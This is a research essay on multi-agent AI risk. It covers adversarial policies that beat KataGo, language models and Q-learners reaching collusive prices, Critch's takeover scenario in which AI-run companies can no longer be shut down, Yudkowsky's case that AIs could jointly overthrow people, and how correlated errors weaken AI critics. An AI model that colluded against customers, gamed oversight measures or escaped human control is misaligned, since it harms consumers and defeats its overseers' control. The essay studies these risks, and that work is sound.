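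Some bets also can't be made or collected. The villagers may be right that the dam will fail, but they can't win the dam agent's wealth if they have nothing to stake, or if the failure destroys both the village and the owners' ability to pay. Nobody can collect a winning bet on human extinction. Betting therefore selects least strongly for accurate beliefs about disasters that would end the betting.

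A coin also lands the same way whatever A and B believe about it, but a rival may respond to what an agent believes. In that case, a false belief can sometimes gain the agent more resources than a true one.

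## Can an agent with a worse model beat one with a better model?

Suppose two dams, run by agents A and B, sell electricity in the same market. The price is 120 minus the total number of units they sell, and the water costs them nothing. If both agents know this, each sells 40 units at a price of 40 and earns 1,600. Neither can earn more by changing only its own sales.

Now suppose A wrongly believes that the price is 150 minus total sales, while B knows the true formula and responds to whatever A does. A sells more because it expects a higher price, and B sells less because A's extra sales lower the price. They settle at 60 units for A and 30 for B. The actual price is 30, so A earns 1,800 and B earns 900.

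A's false belief works as a commitment because it keeps A from cutting its sales. If A knew the truth while B was selling 30 units, it would cut its sales to 45 and earn 2,025. B could foresee this and would have no reason to sell so little, so both would return to selling 40. The mistake helps A only because B sells less in response. If B sold 40 units whatever happened, A would sell 55 and earn 1,375, less than it earns with a correct belief.

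B would also gain from making the same mistake, since it would then earn 1,000 instead of 900. Each dam earns more with the false belief, whatever the other believes, but when both have it, each earns 1,000 instead of 1,600.

### Errors that survive the data

An error this crude wouldn't last, because A expects a price of 60 and keeps seeing 30. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies agents that do learn from data but whose models exclude the truth. In the paper's version of the duopoly, a firm is wrong about how much each unit sold lowers the price and infers the rest of the price formula from what it observes.

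Suppose A thinks each unit sold lowers the price by 0.5, when it really lowers it by 1. A sells 60 units, B sells 30, and the price is 30. A concludes that the price would be 75 if nothing were sold, since 75 − 0.5 × 90 = 30. Given these beliefs, 60 units is the best amount for A to sell, and its price forecast is right every day. A could discover its mistake by selling 50 units while B still sold 30, because it would expect a price of 35 and see 40, but it has no reason to try this.

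If A believes that each unit lowers the price by r, it ends up selling 120/(2r + 1) units.

| A's belief about how much a unit lowers the price | A sells | B sells | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 48 | 1,152 | 2,304 |
| 1 (the truth) | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The error has to be in the right direction and about the right size. The original dam agent, in the bottom row, assumed that its releases had no effect on the price, so it would keep selling until electricity was worthless.

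### Why a winning error needs room to learn

He and Libgober imagine a population with two groups, each with its own model, a set of possible beliefs about the game. Agents meet at random, recognise which group the other belongs to, and choose the action that seems best to them. Each agent adopts the belief in its model that best fits its experience, as measured by relative entropy. The group with the higher actual payoff then grows, but slowly enough for beliefs to settle first. The resident group's model is stable if residents always earn at least as much as newcomers when newcomers are rare enough, and fragile if residents always earn less.

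An agent with a fixed belief can do well in one game and badly in the next. Suppose the electricity price starts at 120 in half of all seasons and at 60 in the rest. Two correct agents each earn 1,600 in the good seasons and 400 in the poor ones, an average of 1,000. An agent that always believes the price starts at 150 earns 1,800 in the good seasons. In the poor ones it sells 75 units, which drives the price to zero, so it averages 900. The agent that thinks each unit lowers the price by 0.5 works out a new starting price each season. It earns 1,800 in the good seasons and 450 in the poor ones, an average of 1,125.

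A milder fixed belief could still beat the correct model in this market, but He and Libgober show that in some environments no fixed belief can. In their example, two games are equally common and the payoff is the chance of a good outcome. Players with the correct model average at most 0.35 against each other. No fixed belief guarantees an average above 0.325 against them, because a belief that helps in one game hurts in the other. Players with a wrong model that gives them a separate belief for each game average 0.4.

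Agents with the winning model have what He and Libgober call an "illusion of control", meaning they think that results depend only on their own actions. For each action, they expect the result that would follow if the other player responded in its own best interest, so they choose what a player who moved first would choose. He and Libgober prove that such a model can beat the correct one whenever moving first would give a player a better result in at least one of the games, provided the data are enough to identify which game is being played and some technical conditions hold.

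Adding false possibilities to a correct model gives no such advantage, because an agent whose model still includes the truth may learn it. To reliably beat an agent with the correct model, an agent needs a model that rules out something the correct one allows.

### When the size of the group matters

A wrong model can fail when few agents hold it and succeed when many do. He and Libgober show this with an investment game. Suppose, for illustration, that two players each invest 1 or 2 units, each unit returns 10 times the total invested by both, and a second unit costs 55. If both invest 1, they get 20 each. If both invest 2, they get 25 each. If one invests 2 and the other invests 1, the first gets 5 and the second gets 30. Each player therefore does better by investing 1, whatever the other does.

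Members of the second group wrongly believe that something subtracts 60 from the return on every unit. To explain the returns they see, they have to overestimate how much investment raises returns. When they are rare, they mostly meet correct players, who invest 1. They conclude that the multiplier is 30, so investing a second unit looks worthwhile even with a partner who invests 1. They invest 2 and get 5, while correct players get 20 from each other.

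When the mistaken group is in the majority, its members mostly meet each other. Both invest 2, and they estimate the multiplier at 25. A second unit now looks worthwhile only if the partner also invests 2, so they get 25 with each other and invest only 1 with correct players, who get 20. The same mistaken model now does better than the correct one. He and Libgober prove that this reversal can't happen between two fixed beliefs. Their theory doesn't explain how the mistaken group would become large.

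In other games, the two kinds of agent can coexist. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. Suppose the game has ten turns and each pass adds 2 to the total payoff, but a player who passes just before the other stops gets 4 less than if they had stopped first. Two players with correct models reason backwards from the last turn, so they stop at once and get nothing. Coarse reasoners assume that an opponent is equally likely to stop at each of its turns, so they keep passing until nearly the end.

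| Average payoff | Against a correct player | Against a coarse reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Correct player | 0 | 11 |
| Coarse reasoner | 6 | 9 |

Correct players exploit coarse ones but do very badly against each other. The two groups do equally well when three quarters of the population reasons coarsely. He and Libgober also consider a more competitive version, in which a player gets nothing whenever the other stops. If coarse reasoners keep passing in the same way in this version, correct players do better whatever the share of each group. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) reports a similar pattern in a simulation where agents evolve mistaken perceptions of their payoffs. In the less competitive settings, these mistakes sustain cooperation, although an agent that suddenly saw its payoffs accurately could exploit its neighbours for a while.

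### How weak players beat KataGo

In a game such as Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, committing to a strategy in advance gives a player no advantage. A player with a worse model of the game can still win if it has a good enough model of its opponent's mistakes.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attackers practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its neural network to predict its moves. The most successful attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. Training this attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that played well above human level, and 72 per cent when KataGo searched 10 million positions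 per move.

An attacker program that beats KataGo, a superhuman Go program, loses to human amateurs. Its model of Go is worse than KataGo's almost everywhere, but it leads the game into the few positions that KataGo misjudges. Human experts then learned its strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. Each worked fairly well against existing attacks but failed against attackers trained to beat it.

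| Defence | Against existing attackers | Against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on examples of the attack | Never lost to the original attacker | One version lost 91% of games to a new kind of attack; a later one, searching far more, lost 56% to a new ring attack |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Soon won over 95% of games against each attacker it trained on | Lost 81% with moderate search to one attacker, and 42% with heavy search to another |
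| A different type of neural network (a transformer) | Lost 2.5% to the original attacker | Lost 78%, even with heavy search |

Searching more positions made KataGo harder to beat but did not stop the attacks. *Beyond the Board*, from FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work, reports that one new attacker won 65 per cent of games against a defended KataGo, and still won 27 per cent when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games needed less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power. Most of the new attacks were still variations on the ring, which a human novice can easily learn to defend against.

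Later work has made the original attack less effective. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined two types of network and cut the attacker's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent in games that began from dangerous positions. They didn't train new attackers against their program, though, and newly trained attackers had beaten Tseng and colleagues' defences. KataGo's developers were still training it to fix blind spots in 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page. It remains far stronger than people in ordinary play. When Shin Jinseo, the world's best professional, played it in 2026, he received a two-stone handicap and extra time to make the match roughly even (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026).

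KataGo's average results didn't reveal the weakness, because ordinary opponents seldom reach the positions where it fails. But the attackers had the unusual advantage of being able to practise as often as they liked against an opponent that never learned from its defeats. An agent that keeps learning, or that its rivals can't copy, should be harder to beat in this way.

### Does fitness beat truth?

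The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and colleagues claim more generally that evolution favours useful perception over true perception. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) describes their "fitness beats truth" theorem, which they published in 2021. In the theorem, two kinds of animal compete in a series of encounters. One uses its senses to work out the most likely state of the world, and the other uses them only to maximise its payoff. The second always drives the first to extinction. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that no species perceives the world as it is.

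Suppose an animal smells a pool that has a 70 per cent chance of being clean and a 30 per cent chance of being poisonous. Drinking from it is worth 10 to the animal if it is clean and −100 if it is poisonous. Drinking from a muddy pool nearby is certain to be worth 2. The truth-seeking animal acts on the most likely state, that the first pool is clean, and loses 23 on average by drinking from it. The fitness-seeking animal takes both possibilities into account and drinks from the muddy pool, gaining 2.

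In this example the winner needs the same probabilities as the loser, so its model is no less accurate. It wins by making better use of them, much as a consequentialist agent does when it maximises expected utility. The truth-seeking animal loses because it acts as if its best guess were certain. This is a good reason not to discard uncertainty, but it is weak evidence that false models win.

*On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) objects that the theorem is circular, since it amounts to saying that evolution favours whatever improves fitness. It also objects that the theorem gives no guidance on which features of the world improve fitness. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, a paper on bees and bats, argues that perceiving space requires true internal models, and that fitness therefore depends on having true models in this case.

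An agent with less information can outperform one with more. In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) consider a world with four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, and every way of grouping them, where an agent can't tell apart states in the same group. If the task is to name the first digit, an agent that perceives only that digit has one bit of information and is always right. An agent that recognises 01 and 11 but can't tell 00 from 10 has 1.5 bits on average and is right 75 per cent of the time. The first agent wins because it makes the distinction that the task requires. Adding distinctions to a grouping without removing any raised the best possible score in 90 of 135 comparisons and never lowered it.

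The theorem also assumes a fixed fitness function, as *n Walks in the Fictional Woods* (2023) points out. Berke and colleagues objected in 2022 that an animal may have to pursue several unrelated goals with a single way of perceiving the world. In the four-state world, suppose the agent may have to name the first digit, name the second, or say whether the two differ. An agent that perceives only the first digit gets the first task right every time and the others half the time, an average of 67 per cent, while an agent that distinguishes all four states is always right. This is a simple case of the result that agents with broad enough goals need accurate models.

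Detail also takes resources to process. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) counts both this processing and an organism's errors against its fitness. An agent that only ever has to name the first digit loses fitness by perceiving the second, however little processing that takes. For the agent with three possible tasks, perceiving the second digit is worthwhile as long as processing the extra bit lowers fitness by less than a third of what a correct answer adds.

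### When the better model wins

Costs aside, a false belief can give an agent a lasting advantage only if others respond to it. In He and Libgober's framework, if each agent's results depend only on its own actions, no wrong model can reliably beat the correct one. The same is true in a single fixed game if agents know how others play on average but can't tell which kind of opponent they are facing. In the electricity market, B gives way to A only because it knows it is dealing with A. In a large market where nobody recognised A, A's mistake would lead it to sell too much.

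Where rivals do respond, it is hard to say in advance which errors will help, because the effect of an error can depend on what else the agent is uncertain about. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications*, the 2022 version of He and Libgober's paper, considers firms that overestimate how similar their rivals' private information is to their own. Against rivals who estimate this correctly, the error raises the biased firms' profits if they also have to learn how strongly sales affect the price, but lowers them if they already know.

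The argument about dominance therefore can't assume that the best predictor will outcompete the rest. But other agents' useful mistakes may not hold back a good predictor, because an agent with an accurate model may be able to get the benefit of A's mistake without making it. If A knows the true price formula and signs a binding contract to deliver 60 units before B decides, B's best response is to sell 30, and A earns 1,800. A can also calculate the best size for the contract, whereas a mistaken agent chooses the best amount only if its error happens to be the right size. The risk is that both agents sign such contracts before either learns of the other's. They would then have to deliver 120 units in total, at a price of zero.

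## Can many agents with partial models cause harm that none of them foresees?

Suppose two dams stand on separate branches of a river that meet above a village. Each dam's agent has a model in which releases of up to 80 units never flood the village, which was true before the other dam opened. Electricity prices peak at the same hour for both, so each releases 60 units, and the combined 120 units flood the village. Neither agent's model includes the other dam, so neither could have predicted the flood.

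A single flood might be bad luck, but a group of agents can also settle into a harmful pattern and stay there, even if each agent keeps learning from the results of its own actions.

### The least wrong model available

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes the equilibrium that such agents reach. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, every agent has correct beliefs and none can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each agent still does what seems best to it, but its beliefs only have to be the least wrong that its model allows.

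An agent's model here is a set of theories, and each theory θ gives the probability Q_θ(y | x) that action x leads to result y. If the agent takes action x with probability σ(x), the misfit of a theory is

K(θ) = Σ σ(x) · E[ ln( Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x) ) ], summing over actions x,

where Q is the true probability, given what everyone else is doing. This is the relative entropy that decided who won the coin bets, averaged over the agent's own actions. In equilibrium, the agent believes only theories with the smallest misfit, and takes only actions that are best according to those beliefs.

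Actions the agent never takes don't count towards the misfit, so a theory can be badly wrong about them and still fit perfectly. The true probabilities also depend on what the other agents do, so one agent's false theory affects the evidence that another learns from. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game of this kind with finitely many possible actions and results has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium. If the agents' behaviour settles down, it settles into one of these equilibria.

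An agent with a false model can still act correctly. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker wrongly believes the tax on each extra pound is the same at every income. If the worker estimates that rate from small changes around their actual income, they still work the right amount. A worker who confuses the rate on the next pound with the average rate works too much.

Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing. Each shop's sales are 1, minus its own price, plus half of the other's price. If both shops knew this, each would charge 0.67, which is the Nash equilibrium, or competitive price. A single owner of both shops would charge 1, the monopoly price. But each shop models its sales as depending only on its own price and falling in a straight line as that price rises.

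| Price both charge | Each sells | Sales each expects to lose per unit of price | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 (the truth) | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Every row is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Each shop sells exactly what it expected to sell, and its price is the best one given its beliefs. In the bottom row, a shop that cut its price to 0.75 would earn 0.56, but it expects to earn only 0.47, so it never tries. Customers pay 50% more than they would under competition, although the shops have made no agreement and neither has a model of the other.

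### How sellers that ignore each other raise their prices

The definition allows both high and low prices. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) work out which prices such sellers would reach. Each seller first tries random prices, independently of the others. It then repeatedly fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, and charges the price that looks best based on that line.

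Suppose both shops start with prices of around 0.5. Each finds that it should charge more, so both prices rise at about the same time. Because its rival has also raised its price, each shop loses fewer customers than if it had raised its price alone. It concludes that customers care little about price and raises its own again. If a shop's rival has tended to move its price by r for each unit that the shop moved its own, the shop will estimate that it loses 1 − 0.5r in sales per unit of price, instead of 1.

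Baek and colleagues prove that when the initial prices vary very little and the shops then continue for long enough, both shops reach the monopoly price if they start below the competitive price or above the monopoly price. If they start between those two prices, they stay where they began. In simulations with moderate random variation and a starting average of 0.66, about a quarter of runs stayed near the competitive price and most of the others ended close to the monopoly price. Simulations based on Boston's rental market also produced prices above the competitive level.

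The effect is weaker when sellers try a wider range of prices at the start, because their prices then move together less. Baek and colleagues also cite two other 2026 papers in which sellers that keep experimenting independently return to the competitive price. More information can also keep prices lower. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison in which learners that could see what every price would have earned ended up competing, while those that saw only the result of the price they charged ended up with higher prices.

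### Learning not to undercut

Sellers that do watch each other can also end up with high prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers that used Q-learning to choose among 15 prices. Neither had a model of demand or of its rival. Each kept a table of 3,375 estimates of future profit, one for each price it could charge after each possible pair of prices in the previous round, with a discount factor of 0.95. A seller updated an estimate whenever it charged that price in that situation. The sellers chose at random at first, then increasingly chose the prices with the highest estimates.

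Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds or more. Across a wide range of settings, the sellers ended up with 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competitive sellers. In the main experiment the figure was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

To find out why the sellers didn't undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to lower its price for a single round. The other lowered its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money more than 95 per cent of the time. Sellers without memory, which therefore could not punish a rival, made only modest gains over competition. Sellers that gave little weight to future profits also made only modest gains, keeping just 16 per cent of the extra profit at a discount factor of 0.35.

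In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) reproduced the high prices and the response to a price cut, but they doubt that punishment keeps prices high. When they switched off learning and tested the finished strategies, they found that the punishment deters only a cut that no profit-maximiser would choose. They think prices stay high because the sellers never try the cuts that would be profitable. If so, the sellers are in much the same position as the two shops in the table. But Calvano and colleagues found that in about half of their sessions, neither seller could have gained by changing its strategy.

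### Petrol stations and language models

Software that learns to set prices became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, changed. No public record shows which stations use the software, so the researchers looked for stations that had abruptly changed their pricing in more than one way at about the same time, for example by responding faster to rivals. Stations that adopt the software may also differ from others in ways that affect their margins, so they used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it to predict whether each of the brand's stations would.

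Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. If the software had simply been better at judging demand, stations without competitors should have gained as well. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. In the 2021 version of the study, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose by about 38 per cent where both of two competing stations adopted it, and did not change where only one did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which would make sense if the software had to learn.

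This is the best evidence that the effect exists outside simulations, though it is indirect. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, note in a summary with the same title that nobody can observe which software each station uses. So the higher margins might come from rivals using the same program or from different programs adapting to each other.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told language models in plain words to maximise a firm's long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation. The models could communicate only through their prices, yet they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed how far prices rose. When the researchers went back to an earlier point in some runs and replaced a model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, prices ended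 up substantially higher. According to the August 2026 version of the paper, the main results also hold for GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that models selling several goods divided the markets between them.

An agent that considers the risk of price wars foresees at least part of the result. The people who gave it the job may not foresee it, since they asked only for profit and may never read the agent's reasoning.

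In other cases, even the agents don't understand what they are doing. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had language models set prices for four firms in a simulated market with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Above the monopoly price, so many customers leave that the firms' profits fall too. When all four firms used OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, prices averaged 2.62 and the firms on average earned less than they would have by competing. When all four used a small Gemini model, in 4 of 20 runs they stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half of the competitive profit. In their written notes, the models described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

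### Does mixing algorithms bring prices down?

Calvano and colleagues suspected that similar algorithms might coordinate more easily. When they gave trained sellers new partners, the share of extra profit fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent. The sellers recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the time they had originally needed to learn. The new partners were the same kind of learner, so the experiment shows that the sellers had adapted to particular partners, but not whether similarity helps them coordinate.

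Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that differences between sellers make high prices harder to sustain. They used versions of DeepSeek-R1, a language model with public weights.

| Pair of sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one concerned only with immediate profit | 10% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
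| A language model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A language model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Two concerned only with immediate profit | about 0% |

The result for patience doesn't show that variety itself lowers prices. The average increase for the two unmixed pairs is 11 per cent, almost the same as the 10 per cent for the mixed pair. Replacing one patient seller with an impatient one removed about half of the increase, and replacing both removed all of it. The pairs that included a Q-learner had only 1,000 rounds, whereas the learners in Calvano and colleagues' experiment took far longer to adjust to a new partner.

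Lee tested variety more directly by comparing mixed markets with the average of unmixed markets that used the same models. The models were the cheapest versions on offer from four companies. Each market had four firms and ran 20 times. The figures are shares of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn, and negative figures mean the firms earned less than under competition.

| Models in the market | Mixed | Average when unmixed |
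|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 4% |
| All four | 2% | 40% |

Mixing models increased the firms' extra profit in three markets and reduced it in four. The average difference across all the markets was not statistically significant, and neither was any single difference after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. The drop with all four models is large enough to be worth testing again, especially as the average price there was 1.41, close to the competitive level.

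Which models are present seems to matter more than how many different models there are. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest price, and its rivals settled slightly below it. This kept prices high, but the rivals took more of the profit. Other studies find that prices can stay high even when sellers differ. Fish and colleagues report that their results hold when firms use different algorithms, and *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) finds that unequal pricing technology can even make collusion worse.

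Differences in patience or information can therefore lower prices, but buying software from different companies doesn't reliably do so. Firms kept 73 per cent of the extra profit in a market with Gemini and DeepSeek, but only 24 per cent in one with DeepSeek alone. A regulator who only counted suppliers would see more variety in the first market.

### Failures outside pricing

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, collects other cases, including the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to US regulators, an investment fund was selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion using a program set to match 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and rapidly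 resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

The fund's program used trading volume to judge how much the market could absorb, and had no variable for whether its own sales were creating that volume. Other researchers dispute how much of the crash the program caused. The fall in the futures market stopped after the exchange's systems paused trading for five seconds.

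Differences between agents can also cause failures. In an experiment in the same report, language models trained on different countries' driving conventions often failed to clear the way for an emergency vehicle. Each model could have been following a rule that works well when everyone follows it.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Critch imagines a much larger failure of this kind. Companies adopt software that helps managers and later replaces them, up to the chief executive. The most automated companies make decisions and deals fastest, so they win business from the rest. Automated companies in materials, construction, power and manufacturing gradually form a "production web" in which they supply one another and need nothing from anyone else.

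Each company does something close to maximising production in its own industry. At first people benefit from cheap goods. By the time people agree that the companies are working against humanity's long-term survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

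| Step in the story | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Companies hand decisions to AI to keep up with rivals | Good for some decisions, including prices; Keppo and colleagues cite Delta Air Lines' use of AI to set some fares |
| AI-run companies jointly harm outsiders without agreeing to | Good in simulations, indirect for petrol stations |
| They come to need no human workers, suppliers or customers | Conjecture |
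| People recognise the danger but can't stop them | Conjecture |
| They use up what people need to survive | Conjecture |

The evidence so far about stopping such companies is fairly encouraging. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested ways of controlling language models that sold goods in a simulated market. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without controls, in 44 per cent when written instructions prohibited it, and in 5.6 per cent when a separate system issued warnings and fines and could suspend offenders. This last method depends on somebody outside the market having power over the sellers, and in Critch's story people lose that power.

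The companies' owners need oxygen too, but they might be unable to prevent the disaster even if their AI systems forecast it, reported it honestly and did what the owners asked. Suppose 100 companies draw on the same groundwater. Each unit is worth 3 to the owner of the company that pumps it and does 10 of damage, shared equally among the 100 owners. An owner whose company pumps one more unit gains 3 and loses 0.1, whatever the others do. If every company pumps one unit, each owner gains 3 and loses 10. All the owners could know this and still keep pumping. A charge of more than 3 per unit would stop them, provided somebody could still read the meters and make the companies pay.

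## Does variety among agents stop any one of them from dominating?

A charge on groundwater works only if someone is strong enough to collect it, and an agent that strong might come to dominate. Audrey Tang proposes many small agents instead, each looking after one community. In an October 2025 conversation about plex's thesis that power-seekers outcompete other agents, Tang and plex agreed on much but disagreed about whether small agents would stay small.

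### Local stewards

Tang would build up to these agents in stages. People would first learn to control the systems they already have, such as the algorithms that recommend posts and videos, and use them to get better at making decisions together. Well-coordinated communities would then create local stewards, which Tang calls "Kamis". A steward would care only about its own community, and its rules would be strategy-proof, meaning that no person or coalition could gain by manipulating them. Tang thinks a steward's moral problems would be fairly easy because they are local. Communities would work out larger questions with each other, one level at a time.

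The village, the farmers and the anglers on the dam's river might each have a steward. If one steward took too much water, the others would have to stop it. Tang therefore wants to start with communities whose technology favours defence over attack, and then have the larger players hold everyone else to the same rules.

plex liked every step except the stewards. A moderately powerful system with some control over its own development will, plex thinks, tend towards clearer thinking and more influence, so it won't stay within its bounds. Competition adds to the pressure. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, superhuman Minds run spaceships full of people, and plex thinks this works because the Minds share values and would unite against one that did something repulsive. If each Mind were out for itself, those that spent less on their passengers would gradually outcompete the rest. A rule that every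 ship must carry 100,000 conscious people would produce only the cheapest form of compliance.

How fast this happens depends on how much the more caring agent spends on others. Suppose two stewards each earn 10 per cent a year on their wealth and reinvest whatever they don't spend. If one spends a fifth of its earnings on its community and the other spends nothing, the second is about six times richer after a century. If the first spends only a fiftieth, the second ends up about 20 per cent richer. Such competition leaves others plenty of time to intervene, though plex expects AI to shorten the process, perhaps to a few years.

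Tang hoped to reverse the economic pressure by making it common knowledge that bounded, steerable systems earn more. Building an unbounded one would then look as irresponsible as manufacturing Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer, and investors would stay away. plex thought unbounded systems would earn more. Tang asked why, in that case, people had stopped making Freon. plex answered that they had reasonably good replacements and were under enough pressure, and that nobody has ever held back a technology as economically and strategically important as AI. Tang pointed out that the replacements were not yet viable on a large scale when governments committed to phasing out chemicals like Freon under the Montreal Protocol, and that the deadline forced companies to develop them.

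The comparison supports Tang on the order of events but is weaker on enforcement. Chemists can test a gas sample for Freon, but nobody has a comparable test for boundedness. plex regards boundedness as a matter of degree, and thinks it is much harder to detect how far somebody has moved towards unbounded systems than to conceal it. Many of the moves would also look innocent, since people hand decisions to AI whenever it is convenient. Tang suggested publishing regional measures of what people want, so that agents couldn't benefit from ignoring it. plex thought this would help until agents learned to produce good figures without good results, and that AI might improve so quickly that this wouldn't take long.

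Neither plex nor Tang thinks variety is enough by itself. Both accept that an agent that neglects its community to build up its strength will win if nobody punishes it. They want something stable at the top that prevents the worst outcomes and leaves room for variety underneath. Both would also count it as a success if people became coordinated enough to notice that the next step was unsafe and not take it. After their discussion, plex still believed that strong AI agents require a theory of alignment that works at any level of capability, but endorsed Tang's work on coordination as a way to improve the chance of finding one.

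### Would different systems act as one?

Stewards that can unite against a rogue agent may also be able to unite against people. Drexler argues that designers can prevent this and lists conditions that make collusion between AI systems easier or harder.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many |
| It can succeed without some of them | It fails unless all of them join |
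| They have similar histories and aims | They have different histories and opposing aims |
| Any two can communicate freely | Information flows through a few narrow channels |
| They meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
| They all know that this is their situation | They have no shared knowledge of it |

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler's 2025 restatement of the argument, describes an organisation along these lines, in which some systems compete to propose plans and others compete to find faults in them. People choose a plan, specialised agents carry it out in small steps, and further systems check the budget and progress. A single honest critic may be enough to expose a dishonest plan. Drexler thinks good engineers would want most of these features anyway, because independent proposals and criticism improve the answers.

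Drexler claims that designers can build groups of systems that don't collude, which is much weaker than claiming that every group will be safe. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* notes that he doesn't think unified agents are impossible. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) counts his early prediction of AI services among his most useful insights.

Yudkowsky objects that if twenty systems much cleverer than people could all gain by cooperating, they would probably find a way, perhaps one their designers had not thought of. Giving them different goals doesn't prevent this. Suppose people control the valley, and two AIs each value controlling the valley itself at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If the AIs overthrow the people and toss a coin for it, each expects 0.5, so both prefer the coup. They would be indifferent only if their goals were exact opposites, so that whatever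 one gained the other lost.

The coup also requires each AI to trust the other to accept the toss, and both must keep the plan secret. If twenty systems know the plan and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, it stays secret 36 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent if they are copies that all make the same choice.

Plotting can be easier in a larger group. A commenter on Drexler's argument observes that dictators purge their inner circles to keep them small, because rebels in a large circle can more easily gather enough support for a coup. Such a coup needs only some of the members, whereas the conspiracies Drexler hopes to prevent need all of them.

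### How different are today's models?

Critics bought from different companies are not independent, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the wrong answers that language models choose in multiple-choice tests. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would have produced 33 per cent. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions mostly had more options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

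Shared errors affect oversight directly. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their answers as correct when they made the same mistakes it did. They also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With twenty firms and independent rankings, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. With the language models' rankings, around 20 per cent got none. Some of the agreement between models may have been justified, since an applicant poorly suited to the job should rank low at every firm.

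Suppose each of three critics misses 10 per cent of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 per cent of dangerous plans get past all three. If half of each critic's misses are plans that any critic would miss, about 5 per cent get through, and adding a fourth critic would hardly reduce that share.

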